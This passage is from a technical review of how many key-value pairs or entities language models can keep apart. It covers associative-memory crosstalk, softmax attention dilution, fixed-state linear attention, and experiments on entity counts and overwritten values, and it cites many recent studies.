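| Plain sum: every best match is right | about 350 |
| Best possible matrix: every best match is right | about 1,160 |

The last two rows come from formulas that hold as d grows without limit, so they may be inaccurate at d = 128. In Barnfield and colleagues' simulations, the transition came at somewhat more pairs than the formula gives for every dimension they tried. They conjecture a correction, d² ≈ K(2 ln K − 3 ln ln K), which would raise the limit for d = 128 to about 1,800 pairs, though the remaining error is unknown.

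The figure of 1,160 also assumes an optimal matrix. For the plain sum, Barnfield and colleagues can guarantee success only when d² exceeds 8K ln K, which gives the figure of 350. The plain sum gets a typical lookup right almost up to the optimal load, but a small number of unlucky pairs fail sooner. Their proof therefore uses a matrix that stores the plain sum in most of the coordinates and reserves a small block for correcting those pairs. For an agent that looks up one customer at a time, the typical lookup is the more relevant standard.

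An overloaded matrix still carries some information. In Barnfield and colleagues' approximation for the plain sum, the median target scores higher than 84 percent of its competitors when the matrix stores as many pairs as it has entries (16,384 for d = 128). About 2,600 wrong values still score higher than the right one, so a later layer would need most of the information required to identify it.

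### Dense memories and softmax attention

A matrix memory fills up quickly because each stored value contributes in direct proportion to its key's overlap with the query. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield proposed dense associative memories, which raise the overlaps to a higher power before using them as weights. Cubing leaves an overlap of 1 unchanged but shrinks a chance overlap of 0.1 to 0.001. In 100 dimensions, crosstalk from random patterns becomes as strong as the signal at about 100 patterns with plain weights and at about 67,000 with cubed ones. (The number isn't a million because cubing gives the occasional larger overlap more influence.)

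Exponential weights suppress weak matches even more, so the number of patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with d. In 2021 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of such a memory, with the weights scaled to add up to one, is the same calculation as softmax attention. The memory's state acts as the query, and the stored patterns act as both keys and values.

Zhong and colleagues calculate how much this raises the capacity of attention. Transformers usually divide each dot product by √d before exponentiating. With that scaling and random Gaussian keys, the noise-to-signal ratio is about K/exp(2(√d − 1)). For d = 128, the ratio reaches 1 at roughly 900 million pairs, compared with 128 pairs for the plain sum. The calculation assumes the most favourable case, in which the query matches its key exactly and the other keys are unrelated to it.

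The extra capacity requires more memory. Softmax attention computes each overlap separately, so a transformer can't merge its pairs into one matrix and has to store the key and value of every token.

### How much weight the target keeps

Suppose an attention head looks over N tokens, and the target's score exceeds each of the other N − 1 scores by a margin m. Dividing the target's exponentiated score by the total gives it a weight of

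w = 1/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−m))

If the margins differ, the target gets at least this much when m is the smallest margin. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves this for attention that looks a fixed number of positions back.

Solving for the margin gives m = ln((N − 1)w/(1 − w)). To keep 90 percent of the weight on the target, the head needs a margin of 9.1 with 1,000 tokens and 16 with a million. Doubling the number of tokens adds only 0.7 to the required margin. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the loss of weight to competitors score dilution. They prove that the margin must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee against the worst case.

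The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but a trained model doesn't necessarily widen its margins at all as the text gets longer. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tested this directly by multiplying a full-attention model's queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, which stretches every margin by the same factor. Without the change, accuracy at finding a single hidden item fell from 99 percent at 16,000 tokens to 1 percent at 64,000. With it, accuracy was 100 percent at both lengths.

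The same change helped less when the text also contained similar items under other keys. Accuracy on that task rose from 0 to 83 percent at 64,000 tokens, compared with 98 percent at 16,000. On a task that required following chains of variable assignments, the model's accuracy stayed at about 20 percent at every length. Wider margins can recover much of the accuracy lost as the text gets longer, but they do not remove the difficulty of the task itself.

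Near-duplicates of the target reduce its weight far more than ordinary text does. If 50 competitors score 2 below the target, its weight is at most 1/(1 + 50e^(−2)), or 13 percent, even if the rest of the context receives none. By contrast, a million competitors that score 16 below the target take only about 10 percent of the weight combined.

Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks in which the answer stayed fixed while the surrounding text grew. In one, the models searched for a bug in 5 to 10,000 lines of code, and in the other, for a faulty entry in a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions. Accuracy fell steeply in both. Every added transaction looks much like the faulty one, so the transaction task increases both the length of the text and the number of similar competitors. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov,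 Burtsev and State, 2026) also reports that extra background text lowers the attention on a fixed supporting fact. Only experiments that intervene inside the model can show whether misplaced attention causes the wrong answers.

A low attention weight on the target does not always produce a wrong answer. With random keys of 128 dimensions and the usual scaling, the target scores about 11.3 and the other tokens score around 0. At about 50,000 tokens, the other tokens together hold half the weight. If their values are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the head returns the right address at half strength with very little noise. The weaker signal could matter in a crowded residual stream, but it does not directly suggest a particular wrong address. If a single other customer held that half of the weight, the head would return an even blend of the two customers' addresses, which would directly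 suggest a particular wrong one.

### What similar keys do

In a matrix memory, similar keys cause crosstalk that extra space can't remove. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, analyse a plain-sum memory that first expands each key into R random features. When the values are unrelated, its noise-to-signal ratio is approximately

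(K − 1)/R + Σ cⱼ²

where cⱼ is the similarity between the target's key and the key of pair j. Increasing R reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose the keys of four other customers each have a similarity of 0.5 with Anna's. The second term is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the retrieved vector's cosine with her address cannot exceed about 0.71, however large the memory is. Raising this limit requires making the keys less similar. Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic keys, image representations from several vision models, and medical scans. Its predictions closely matched the measured retrieval quality.

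In an extreme case, some linear-attention models apply a function to their keys that makes every entry positive, so all the keys share a large common component. In Qiao's tests on random inputs, the average cosine between two such keys was 0.685. The memory could faithfully reconstruct only one pair at every dimension up to 256, and the number it could identify by best match rose only from 2 to 5 across those dimensions. Subtracting the average key before storage restored the usual capacity.

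If every two keys have an overlap of c, querying the memory with the first key returns (1 − c)v₁ + c(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K). The second term weights all the stored values equally, so it is the same for every query and contains no information about which customer the agent asked for.

In softmax attention, similarity between keys narrows the margin between the target's score and a competitor's. If the query points along the target's key and all keys have the same length, a competitor whose key has cosine c with the target's scores c times as much as the target. With a target score of 11.3, a cosine of 0.82 leaves a margin of 2, the same as for the fifty near-duplicates above. A modest difference in similarity can greatly change a competitor's weight. At a cosine of 0.5, the margin would be about 5.7, and fifty such competitors would take only 15 percent of the weight.

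A key space of moderate width has room for many well-separated keys. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) considers 100,000 keys in which no two have a cosine above 0.2 in absolute value. Random keys need about 1,150 dimensions to meet this condition, but an explicit construction needs only 361, and no arrangement can meet it in fewer than 25. Two customers called Berg who ordered the same product may still get similar keys, because the separation also depends on what the model learned to write into the keys.

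The projection from the residual stream to the keys adds another constraint. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) examines how many fixed relations between tokens, such as "this token should attend to that one", a layer's weights can encode. The total width of the layer's keys across all heads must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relations divided by the width of the token embeddings. Even when each token has only one target, many narrow heads can encode more relations than a few wide ones of the same total width, because each head has fewer relations to keep separate. This limit applies to relations learned in training, so it does not directly give the number of customers a session can contain.

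### Models with a fixed-size memory

The state of a linear-attention model is a matrix. Its size is fixed, as is the size of the state in related recurrent designs such as Mamba. One head with 128-dimensional keys and values has a state of 16,384 numbers. A softmax head with the same dimensions stores 256 numbers per token, so it holds more than that after 64 tokens. The fixed-state head therefore has less room in longer texts, and it also lacks the exponential weights that suppress chance overlaps.

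Many newer designs improve on the plain sum. A forget gate fades old contents to make room for new ones. The delta rule, used in DeltaNet, first reads what the memory returns for a key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. This corrects for some of the overlap between keys, but the state stays the same size.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that for a simplified Mamba layer to recall facts with high probability, its state must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their guarantee for every possible set of facts requires a state that grows with the square of that product. Single sums have a similar gap between typical and worst-case sets. The measured accuracy of trained models follows the predicted curve, although the prediction for the full Mamba design needs one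 additional fitted constant.

The most detailed recent measurements are in Lindqvist and Orvieto's *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026). They trained small models on lists of random key-value pairs and then tested recall of the values. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or 8, 32 and 128 pairs for states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. Enlarging the linear-attention model from 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters while keeping the state fixed made little difference. Accuracy declined smoothly with the number of pairs, as expected from crosstalk without feedback. Softmax attention solved all the settings in which they compared it.

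With 4,096 possible values, a best-match lookup in an ideal matrix would need about 2 ln 4,096 ≈ 17 numbers per pair, so the trained models achieve roughly half of the best possible capacity. The comparison is approximate because Lindqvist and Orvieto count correct answers, while the theorem requires every answer to be correct.

The relation also held at a realistic scale. Lindqvist and Orvieto used it to predict that one layer with the state size of their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

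Two other experiments showed the same dependence on state size. In *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), each doubling of the state roughly doubled the number of pairs a linear-attention model could store, and making the state sixteen times larger added only 8 percent to the non-embedding parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention needed a larger state as the number of pairs rose, while full softmax attention averaged at least 99.9 percent in every setting.

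Language models with fixed-size states often fail well below these limits. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary text and measured how well they could copy a passage that had just appeared, supplying the correct preceding words at each step. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95 percent of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did barely better than it would have without seeing the passage. After training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8 percent with the same state size.

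The model had enough space, but ordinary training had not taught it to use that space. Only 1.7 percent of the tokens in the researchers' text sample completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same context, so training offers little reward for exact recall. When the researchers added repeated sentences and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text, all four designs they tested matched an ordinarily trained softmax model on distant word pairs. The changes slightly worsened general language modelling.

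This makes failures in trained models hard to interpret. Ghriss and Chakraborty report that Gated DeltaNet, a 340-million-parameter model that combines the delta rule with a forget gate, scored only 0.004 at retrieving long random identifiers. Its memory may have been full, but a model that never learned to store such strings would produce the same result. Full attention can also fail. Even after copy training, Lindqvist and Orvieto's softmax model fell to 3 percent on passages of 8,192 tokens, twice the length it had trained on, although it still had every token in memory.

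### Competitors, similarity and length

For a transformer with full attention, the theory predicts that the number of similar competitors matters more than the length of the text. Suppose Pete's address scores 20 and unrelated tokens score around 0. A million unrelated tokens then receive well under 1 percent of the attention weight. Ten customers whose keys have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with Pete's receive 57 percent, whether the session contains 2,000 tokens or 200,000.

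If the theory is right, plain filler should reduce accuracy only slightly at lengths the model can handle, while each additional customer with a similar key should make the agent more likely to return that customer's address. This prediction depends on the model keeping large margins between the target and unrelated text, and the query-scaling experiment shows that it may fail to do so far beyond familiar lengths.

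## Experiments that vary the number of entities

If crosstalk causes entity confusion, recall should fall as entities are added, and wrong answers should come mostly from the entity most similar to the target. Recall in small open language models does fall as entities are added, often before the list reaches ten. But Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the models' wrong answers came from the most similar entity no more often than chance would predict. One frontier model has recalled thousands of facts from a single prompt almost without error.

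### The task and its two statistics

Each trial in Ravulapalli and Chadha's study lists K entities, each paired with a one-token task, followed by D filler tokens and a question about a randomly chosen entity. A trial counts as correct if the model scores the right task highest among the 25 possible tasks as the next token.

A random choice among all 25 tasks is right 4 percent of the time. A model that retains the list of tasks but not which entity had each one can reach 1/K accuracy by choosing randomly from that list, which is 33 percent with three pairs.

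The statistics k* and K₅₀ both give the load at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's score on a single pair to chance (4 percent). For a model that gets 96 percent of single pairs right, the halfway mark is 50 percent. The first, k*, is the smallest tested load at which recall is below this mark. K₅₀ comes from a smooth curve (a logistic function of log K) fitted to the scores at all loads, so it can lie between tested loads.

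Each model's own single-pair score serves as the reference because some models have trouble with the task even with nothing to confuse. Pythia-160M, from a series of open models that differ mainly in size, gets only 59 percent of single pairs right. A fixed standard would make its capacity seem very small, even though part of its problem is the basic lookup. The method fails for a model that is near chance with one pair, so Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded Pythia-70M, which scored 7 percent.

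Halfway is a lenient standard for an agent. On the fitted curve, the load at which a model keeps a fraction q of its single-pair performance above chance is

K_q = K₅₀ · ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. A model with a K₅₀ of 20 and a steepness of 1.8 keeps 90 percent of its performance up to about six pairs. With a steepness of 1, it does so only up to about two. Models with a higher K₅₀ tended to have gentler curves, so the model with the highest K₅₀ may not be the best choice for work that requires near-perfect recall.

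### Model size and training

For eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, Ravulapalli and Chadha fit

K₅₀ = cN^0.82

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore raises K₅₀ by about 77 percent. The fit gives roughly 11 pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 27 for one with 3 billion. It explains 73 percent of the variance (R² = 0.73), but individual models can be far from the line. OPT-1.3B has a K₅₀ of 38, almost three times what the fit gives for its size. The eleven models come from only four families, and the confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found the relation after seeing the data and say that it needs a preregistered replication.

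An exponent of 0.82 is higher than we would expect if crosstalk in a single vector set the limit. A transformer's parameter count N grows roughly with the square of its width, and faster if the number of layers grows too, so a capacity proportional to width would grow no faster than about N^0.5. The capacity of a memory matrix read by best match grows almost with the square of the width, so it could grow almost in proportion to N. But larger models differ in more than width, so we can't identify the mechanism from the exponent alone.

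A wider sweep measured only k* in 30 models from ten families, with up to 12 billion parameters. In the 29 usable models, k* ranged from 3 to 24. The test had only 24 entities to list, so the three models that reached 24 may be able to hold more.

Size explains little of this range. The Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters had a k* of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4, respectively. The power law would give a 16-fold increase from the smallest to the largest. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, k* rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 10 at 1.5 billion and at least 24 at 3 billion, but was only 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for those with newer ones. Among the eleven models with smooth curves and up to 3 billion parameters, however, the recipe made no detectable difference once size was taken into account.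 Only three of the eleven had newer recipes, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The two sets of measurements also differ for individual models. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 in the sweep but a K₅₀ of 38. The three GPT-2 models have a k* of 3 in the sweep, but they did too poorly on a single pair to be included in the later measurement. These differences make the absolute numbers hard to apply outside the test that produced them.

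The flat Pythia results may be specific to recalling lists. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models are generally better at following entities through a narrative. Human readers' accuracy on one version of the task fell from 87 percent on the simplest narratives to 65 percent on the most complex. The study attributes this drop to the number of entities and relations readers had to track, because it found that the drop was not explained by how recently the narrative had mentioned the relevant information.

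Training directly on the task also raises the number of pairs a network can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a transformer with 5 million parameters from scratch on the task, and it learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. The power law, extended down to that size, predicts 0.14 pairs. The comparison is loose, because 3.7 is an estimate of the number of pairs at which training still tends to succeed, and a capacity below one pair has no meaning. Still, the result shows that a very small network can learn to keep several pairs apart. Among successful runs, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the training steps needed by four to six.

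### The effect of filler

Unrelated filler greatly reduced these models' accuracy, although in theory it should do little harm at lengths a model can handle. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models answered between 27 and 96 percent of the questions correctly, with a median of 54 percent. After 256 tokens of filler, no model scored above 31 percent and the median was 20 percent. Guessing among the eight listed tasks would give 12.5 percent.

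Filler also reduced recall of a single pair, by a median of 14 percentage points in the twelve models with full recall curves. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost less than 2 points and Pythia-410M lost 54. Crosstalk between entities can't explain this loss because there was only one entity, but the content of the filler might interfere.

Whether filler lowers capacity depends on the reference score. The median model kept 54 percent of its K₅₀ when measured against the single-pair score without filler, and 96 percent when measured against the single-pair score with filler.

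A fall in measured capacity can come entirely from worse recall of single pairs. Suppose that chance is 4 percent and filler lowers a model's single-pair score from 94 to 67 percent, leaving 70 percent of its original performance above chance. The old halfway mark, midway between chance and the original score, was 49 percent correct. To stay above that mark, the model now has to keep 71 percent of its new single-pair performance above chance (0.5/0.7 = 0.71) instead of 50 percent. It therefore crosses the mark at a smaller load, even if each added pair does the same proportional damage as before.

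That explanation doesn't seem to account for the eight-pair result. If filler only took 14 points off the single-pair score, the median with eight pairs should have fallen from 54 to about 46 percent, but it fell to 20. The difference may arise because the two tests used different sets of models. Filler may also lower scores more when the model has more pairs to keep apart.

### Which wrong answer the model gives

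To test whether overlap explains the errors, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how much the residual-stream vectors at the listed entities' tokens overlapped. Across the 29 models, k* correlated negatively with this overlap (−0.52) and positively with the number of dimensions the vectors spread over (+0.64). Crosstalk would produce this pattern, but so would any improvement in training that affects both recall and the vectors' geometry.

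The correlations are also weaker evidence than 29 independent models would provide. Models from the same family share much of their design and training data, so there are closer to ten independent cases. When Ravulapalli and Chadha accounted for this in their comparison of older and newer training recipes, the confidence intervals for both geometric differences included zero. They had also lost the measurement script and could not verify which token the vectors came from.

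Comparing trials within the same model avoids the differences between model families. For seven models, Ravulapalli and Chadha used the queried pair's position in the list to predict which trials would fail, then checked whether adding the overlap improved the prediction. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed trial receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

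Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.593 to 0.843. Adding the overlap changed it by between −0.0005 and +0.0048, which is practically nothing.

The models' wrong answers did not favour the most similar entity either. They gave the task of the entity with the greatest overlap 12 to 19 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Tasks from neighbouring positions in the list appeared no more often than expected by chance, so simple confusion between neighbours doesn't explain the errors. *Mixing Mechanisms* predicts models' answers much more accurately by combining position with two other ways of retrieving a pair.

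This is the most direct evidence against the idea that overlapping entity vectors cause the mix-ups, but it leaves several possibilities open. The entities in the test were already very distinct. List position accounted for over 98 percent of the variance between the vectors in seven of the eight models for which Ravulapalli and Chadha report this check. With position removed, the mean squared cosine between entities was between 0.006 and 0.009, which corresponds to a typical cosine below 0.1. Overlaps this small can do little damage, so the result may not hold for customers called Anna Berg and Anne Berg. (The median squared cosines in the comparison across models were 0.18 for newer recipes and 0.39 for older ones. These are at least twenty times larger, which makes the loss of the script more serious.)

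The vectors also come from before the model has read the assigned task. A probe there identified the entity perfectly, but its accuracy on the task was close to chance. Such a vector can help the model locate the pair later but can't contain the pair. Attention heads compare keys, which are projections of the residual stream, and two nearly orthogonal vectors can still have similar keys. Crosstalk could also arise at the end of the question, where the model combines the retrieved information. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend measuring there, since probes recovered the retrieved task 51 to 86 percent of the time in five models.

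### Lost storage or failed access

A recall curve can't show whether a model has lost a pair or has failed to find it. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove this with a simple model of recall. Suppose the model still holds the pair with probability s and, if it does, finds it with probability a. If either step fails, it guesses and is right with probability b. Its recall is then

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Recall depends on s and a only through their product. With b = 0.04 and a recall of 52 percent, the product is 0.5. The model may have kept half of the pairs and found all of those, or kept every pair and found half. This ambiguity exists at every load and with any amount of filler, so more data of this kind would not resolve it. The design of full attention makes failed access more plausible than failed storage, but recall scores can't confirm it. Telling them apart requires changing activations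 inside the model.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of pairs. A list of 20 pairs takes about four times as many tokens as a list of five and puts the average pair further from the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose a test that holds length and the position of the queried pair constant, but they have not run it.

### More items in the same length of text

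*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length constant. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia passages. Two to four of them contained the facts needed for the answer, and the rest covered related topics. The researchers removed some of the unneeded passages and lengthened the others with text from the same articles, keeping the needed facts in similar positions. With fewer documents, scores for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 improved by 5 to 10 percent on average, while Qwen2 scored about the same throughout.

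When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages as distractors instead of related ones, the larger models did better with more documents. The harm therefore came from related documents, not from their number alone. This result is consistent with crosstalk, but misplaced attention would also produce it, because related passages draw more attention than random ones.

The number of entities can have a much larger effect when their values keep changing. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with two keys to below 5 percent with 46, even though the texts were the same length.

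Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, varied length and the number of items separately in tasks that require a model to process every item, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had handled correctly when given one at a time. All 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did noticeably worse above 200 items, and success rates were below 20 percent at 2,000.

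To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates for the same number of items barely changed. Because of cost, they ran this test only on open models and cheaper commercial ones. The filler also repeated the same few sentences, which may be easier to ignore than varied text. Even so, filler affected these models far less than it did the small models in the binding study.

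Chen and colleagues' results do not show that the items interfere with one another. An answer counts as correct only if the final total is exactly right, so independent errors on single items compound, as they do over the steps of a long task. Models also made mistakes when combining the individual results, sometimes after getting every item right.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each lookup separately. GPT-4o mini received a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and applied them to a meaningless text. Each word due for replacement counted as one trial, giving 642,430 trials. A statistical model separated the effect of the number of rules from the effects of text length, the word's position and the share of words to be replaced.

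By this measure, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95 percent accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. A limit on how many rules the model can store would not by itself explain why that number halves when the model has to apply them more often. Kutomanov's estimates are easier to use than a midpoint because they give the load at a stated, fairly high accuracy.

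### Frontier models

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a low general limit. Zahn and Chana expected similar facts to interfere with one another, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on lists of invented drug measurements, each with a compound, a target, a type of test and a value. The model's average accuracy was 99 to 100 percent at every list size from 10 to 7,000 facts, and the largest list nearly filled its context window. It also made no errors on a list of 1,000 facts that differed from their closest neighbours only in the name of a gene mutation. The vectors for these near-duplicates had cosine similarities above 0.95.

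That similarity may not exist inside Claude, because its later layers may represent the mutations quite differently. The questions also named the compound and target, so an attention head could match them directly to the right entry. An agent that reads "send his parcel again" has no name to match and must first work out who "he" is. At the larger sizes, Zahn and Chana asked 30 questions in each of five runs, so they could have missed an error rate of 1 or 2 percent at any one size. GPT-4o did far worse on the same task and got every question wrong with 3,000 facts. Zahn and Chana suggest that it may have hit a hard context limit or refused to answer, so its errors may not be a failure of memory.

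Another test uses no distinguishing names. Several identical requests appear in a long conversation full of similar ones, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored nearly 100 percent with four identical requests in conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, but 77 percent with eight requests at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. More identical requests thus clearly lowered the score at similar lengths. Length also mattered, since the model scored 98 percent with eight requests in conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

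OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra has largely closed this gap. According to scores listed by the software developer Simon Willison, it reached 100 percent with eight requests at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent at 512,000 to a million. If crosstalk caused GPT-5.2's errors on this test, newer models avoid most of it.

These scores are also hard to compare with the binding study because GPT-5.2 could reason at length before answering, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha read the answer from a single next-token prediction. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with and without written reasoning on three types of problem, including whether a path connects two points in a network. Without reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew, but with any level of reasoning it was nearly perfect. A model that writes out its reasoning can look up one entity at a time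 and write down each result before moving to the next, so it may be able to keep far more customers apart than it could in a single pass.

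## Experiments in which values are overwritten

Facts often change during a long session. If Ann moves house, the agent's text contains two addresses for her, and only one is current. In tests from 2025 and early 2026, most language models failed to give the current value when each fact had changed many times. The average accuracy of 39 models fell to 3 percent at 300 values per fact. Wrong values were almost always outdated values of the right item, and fewer than one error in a hundred came from a different item.

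### Streams of updates

Wang and Sun, in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of pairs in which the same keys kept receiving new values. A very short stream might read:

visual art: fresco; tools: chisel; visual art: mosaic; landform: delta; tools: wrench; landform: canyon

The model then has to give the latest value of each key, here mosaic, wrench and canyon. The full test had 46 keys with between 3 and 400 values each, so the longest streams contained 18,400 pairs. The updates came in random order, except that no key appeared twice in a row. When earlier values make the latest one harder to recall, psychologists call this proactive interference.

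In the theory of associative memory, overwriting a value is the extreme case of similar keys. A plain-sum memory matrix would store every value of "visual art" under the same key, so a lookup would return their sum, which doesn't show which value came last. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each mention, but the words "visual art" match every mention equally well, so only information about order can give the latest one a higher score.

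Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates per key. Mid-sized models also started out perfect, but all except one fell to zero.

An attention head would produce a similar decline if it scored the latest value above each older one by a fixed margin. The weight on the latest value would then fall from 90 to 10 percent as the number of older values grew 81-fold, and the curve would be nearly straight in the middle if that number were plotted on a logarithmic scale. Crosstalk between random vectors would produce a steeper fall. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, accuracy drops from about 89 percent to about 12 percent when the load rises only fivefold. The observed decline is gradual, so it fits misplaced attention somewhat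 better, although attention weight is not the same as accuracy.

When the updates arrived in a strict sequence instead of a random shuffle, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Neither a fixed margin nor simple crosstalk predicts such a sudden drop.

### Asking for fewer keys

Longer streams contain both more text and more competing values. To separate the two, Wang and Sun kept all 46 keys in the stream, with 125 or 350 updates each, and changed only how many keys the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick's collapse between two and 46 tracked keys comes from this condition, so the text held the same number of competing values in both cases.

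In a companion experiment, the stream contained only the keys that the model had to report. Accuracy for a given number of reported keys was almost the same in the two experiments. With two reported keys and 125 updates per key, the other 44 keys added 5,500 pairs to the text but barely lowered accuracy. This is evidence against crosstalk between entities, because if everything in the text caused crosstalk, those extra pairs should have lowered accuracy much more.

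Wang and Sun conclude that the tracked keys compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. The drop in accuracy with more keys could also arise while the model writes its answer. In a reply that covers 46 keys, early mistakes can affect many later answers, and Kutomanov similarly found that GPT-4o mini could handle fewer rules when it had to apply them more often. The instruction before the stream named the keys to track, so a model tracking only two could also have marked the relevant updates as it read them. In either case, an agent that needs the current state of 46 orders may do better to ask about a few at a time.

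Longer values lowered accuracy even faster. Wang and Sun kept 20 updates per key and joined several words into each value, such as "AppleOrangeBanana". Every model scored below 40 percent at ten words per value, and most scored close to zero at forty. They see value length as another load on the same limited resource, much as long words are harder for people to remember.

Accumulated errors on individual words would produce much the same numbers. If an answer counts only when every word is right, a model that gets each word right 91 percent of the time gets 39 percent of ten-word values right and about 2 percent of forty-word values. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold in practice, but accuracy can fall steeply with length without a shared memory resource.

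To find out what distinguishes the more resistant models, Wang and Sun scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Across 30 models, size class predicted this score, but context window length did not. Together they explained 26 percent of the variance. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models of the same total size and often did worse.

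### First value or latest value

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models but asked separately for the latest and the first value of each key in the same streams. When later values make the first one harder to recall, this is called retroactive interference. Since the text is identical for both questions, any difference in accuracy must come from which value the question asks for.

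Every model gave the first value for a key more accurately than the latest one. Average accuracy on the first value was 96 percent with 50 values per key, 73 percent with 100, 46 percent with 200 and 25 percent with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with three values per key to 3 percent with 300. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new material interfering with their memory of old material more than the reverse.

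Chattaraj and Raj scored each model's recall of first values and of latest values by the area under its accuracy curve (maximum about 188). Estimated parameter count explained 49 percent of the variance in first-value scores but only 6 percent in latest-value scores, which was not distinguishable from zero. The correlation between the two scores was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.49. If one capacity limited both kinds of recall, models that did well on one should also have done well on the other.

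They suggest that feature superposition explains the difference. A larger network has more room for nearly orthogonal directions, so later values damage the first one less. Finding the latest value depends instead on how attention selects among competing values. They have not tested this explanation inside any model, and they note that two bottlenecks in a single process could give the same results.

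The size comparison also rests on weak data. Companies don't publish the sizes of most commercial models. Chattaraj and Raj's estimates assign 2.5 trillion parameters to each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, although the smaller versions exist because they are cheaper to run. Wang and Sun analyzed only open models and found that size did predict recall of the latest value.

The low correlation depends heavily on six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 recalled first values almost perfectly but scored only 22.0 on latest values, as did o4-mini. A model gets exactly this score if it answers every question correctly when each key has three values and none when each key has ten or more. This sudden drop looks more like a failure to produce an answer than a memory limit, and Wang and Sun report that reasoning models often ran out of room for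 output on this task. Among the other 33 models in Chattaraj and Raj's list, the correlation between the two scores is 0.48. Each score therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in the other, so a single capacity still explains the results poorly.

Accuracy on the latest value was also unstable. With 200 or more values per key, it jumped between over 85 percent and under 5 percent from one stream to the next. If the 46 keys succeeded or failed independently with even odds, nearly every stream would score between 35 and 65 percent, so something must affect the whole reply at once. Chattaraj and Raj suspect that attention concentrates on either the early values or the recent ones. A model might also start its reply by copying from the wrong part of the stream and continue from there.

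Claude Opus 4.5 was the main exception to the gap between the two questions, scoring 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values. The seven Claude models in the study, including two small Haiku models, had the seven highest scores for latest values. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Chattaraj and Raj's view that the weakness is built into transformer attention and does not improve with scale. Some aspect of Anthropic's training probably matters more than model size.

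### Old values of the right key

The wrong answers tell us more about entity confusion than the accuracy scores do. Chattaraj and Raj classified 5,409 errors on first values and 9,753 errors on latest values, from a larger group of 54 models:

| What the model returned | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
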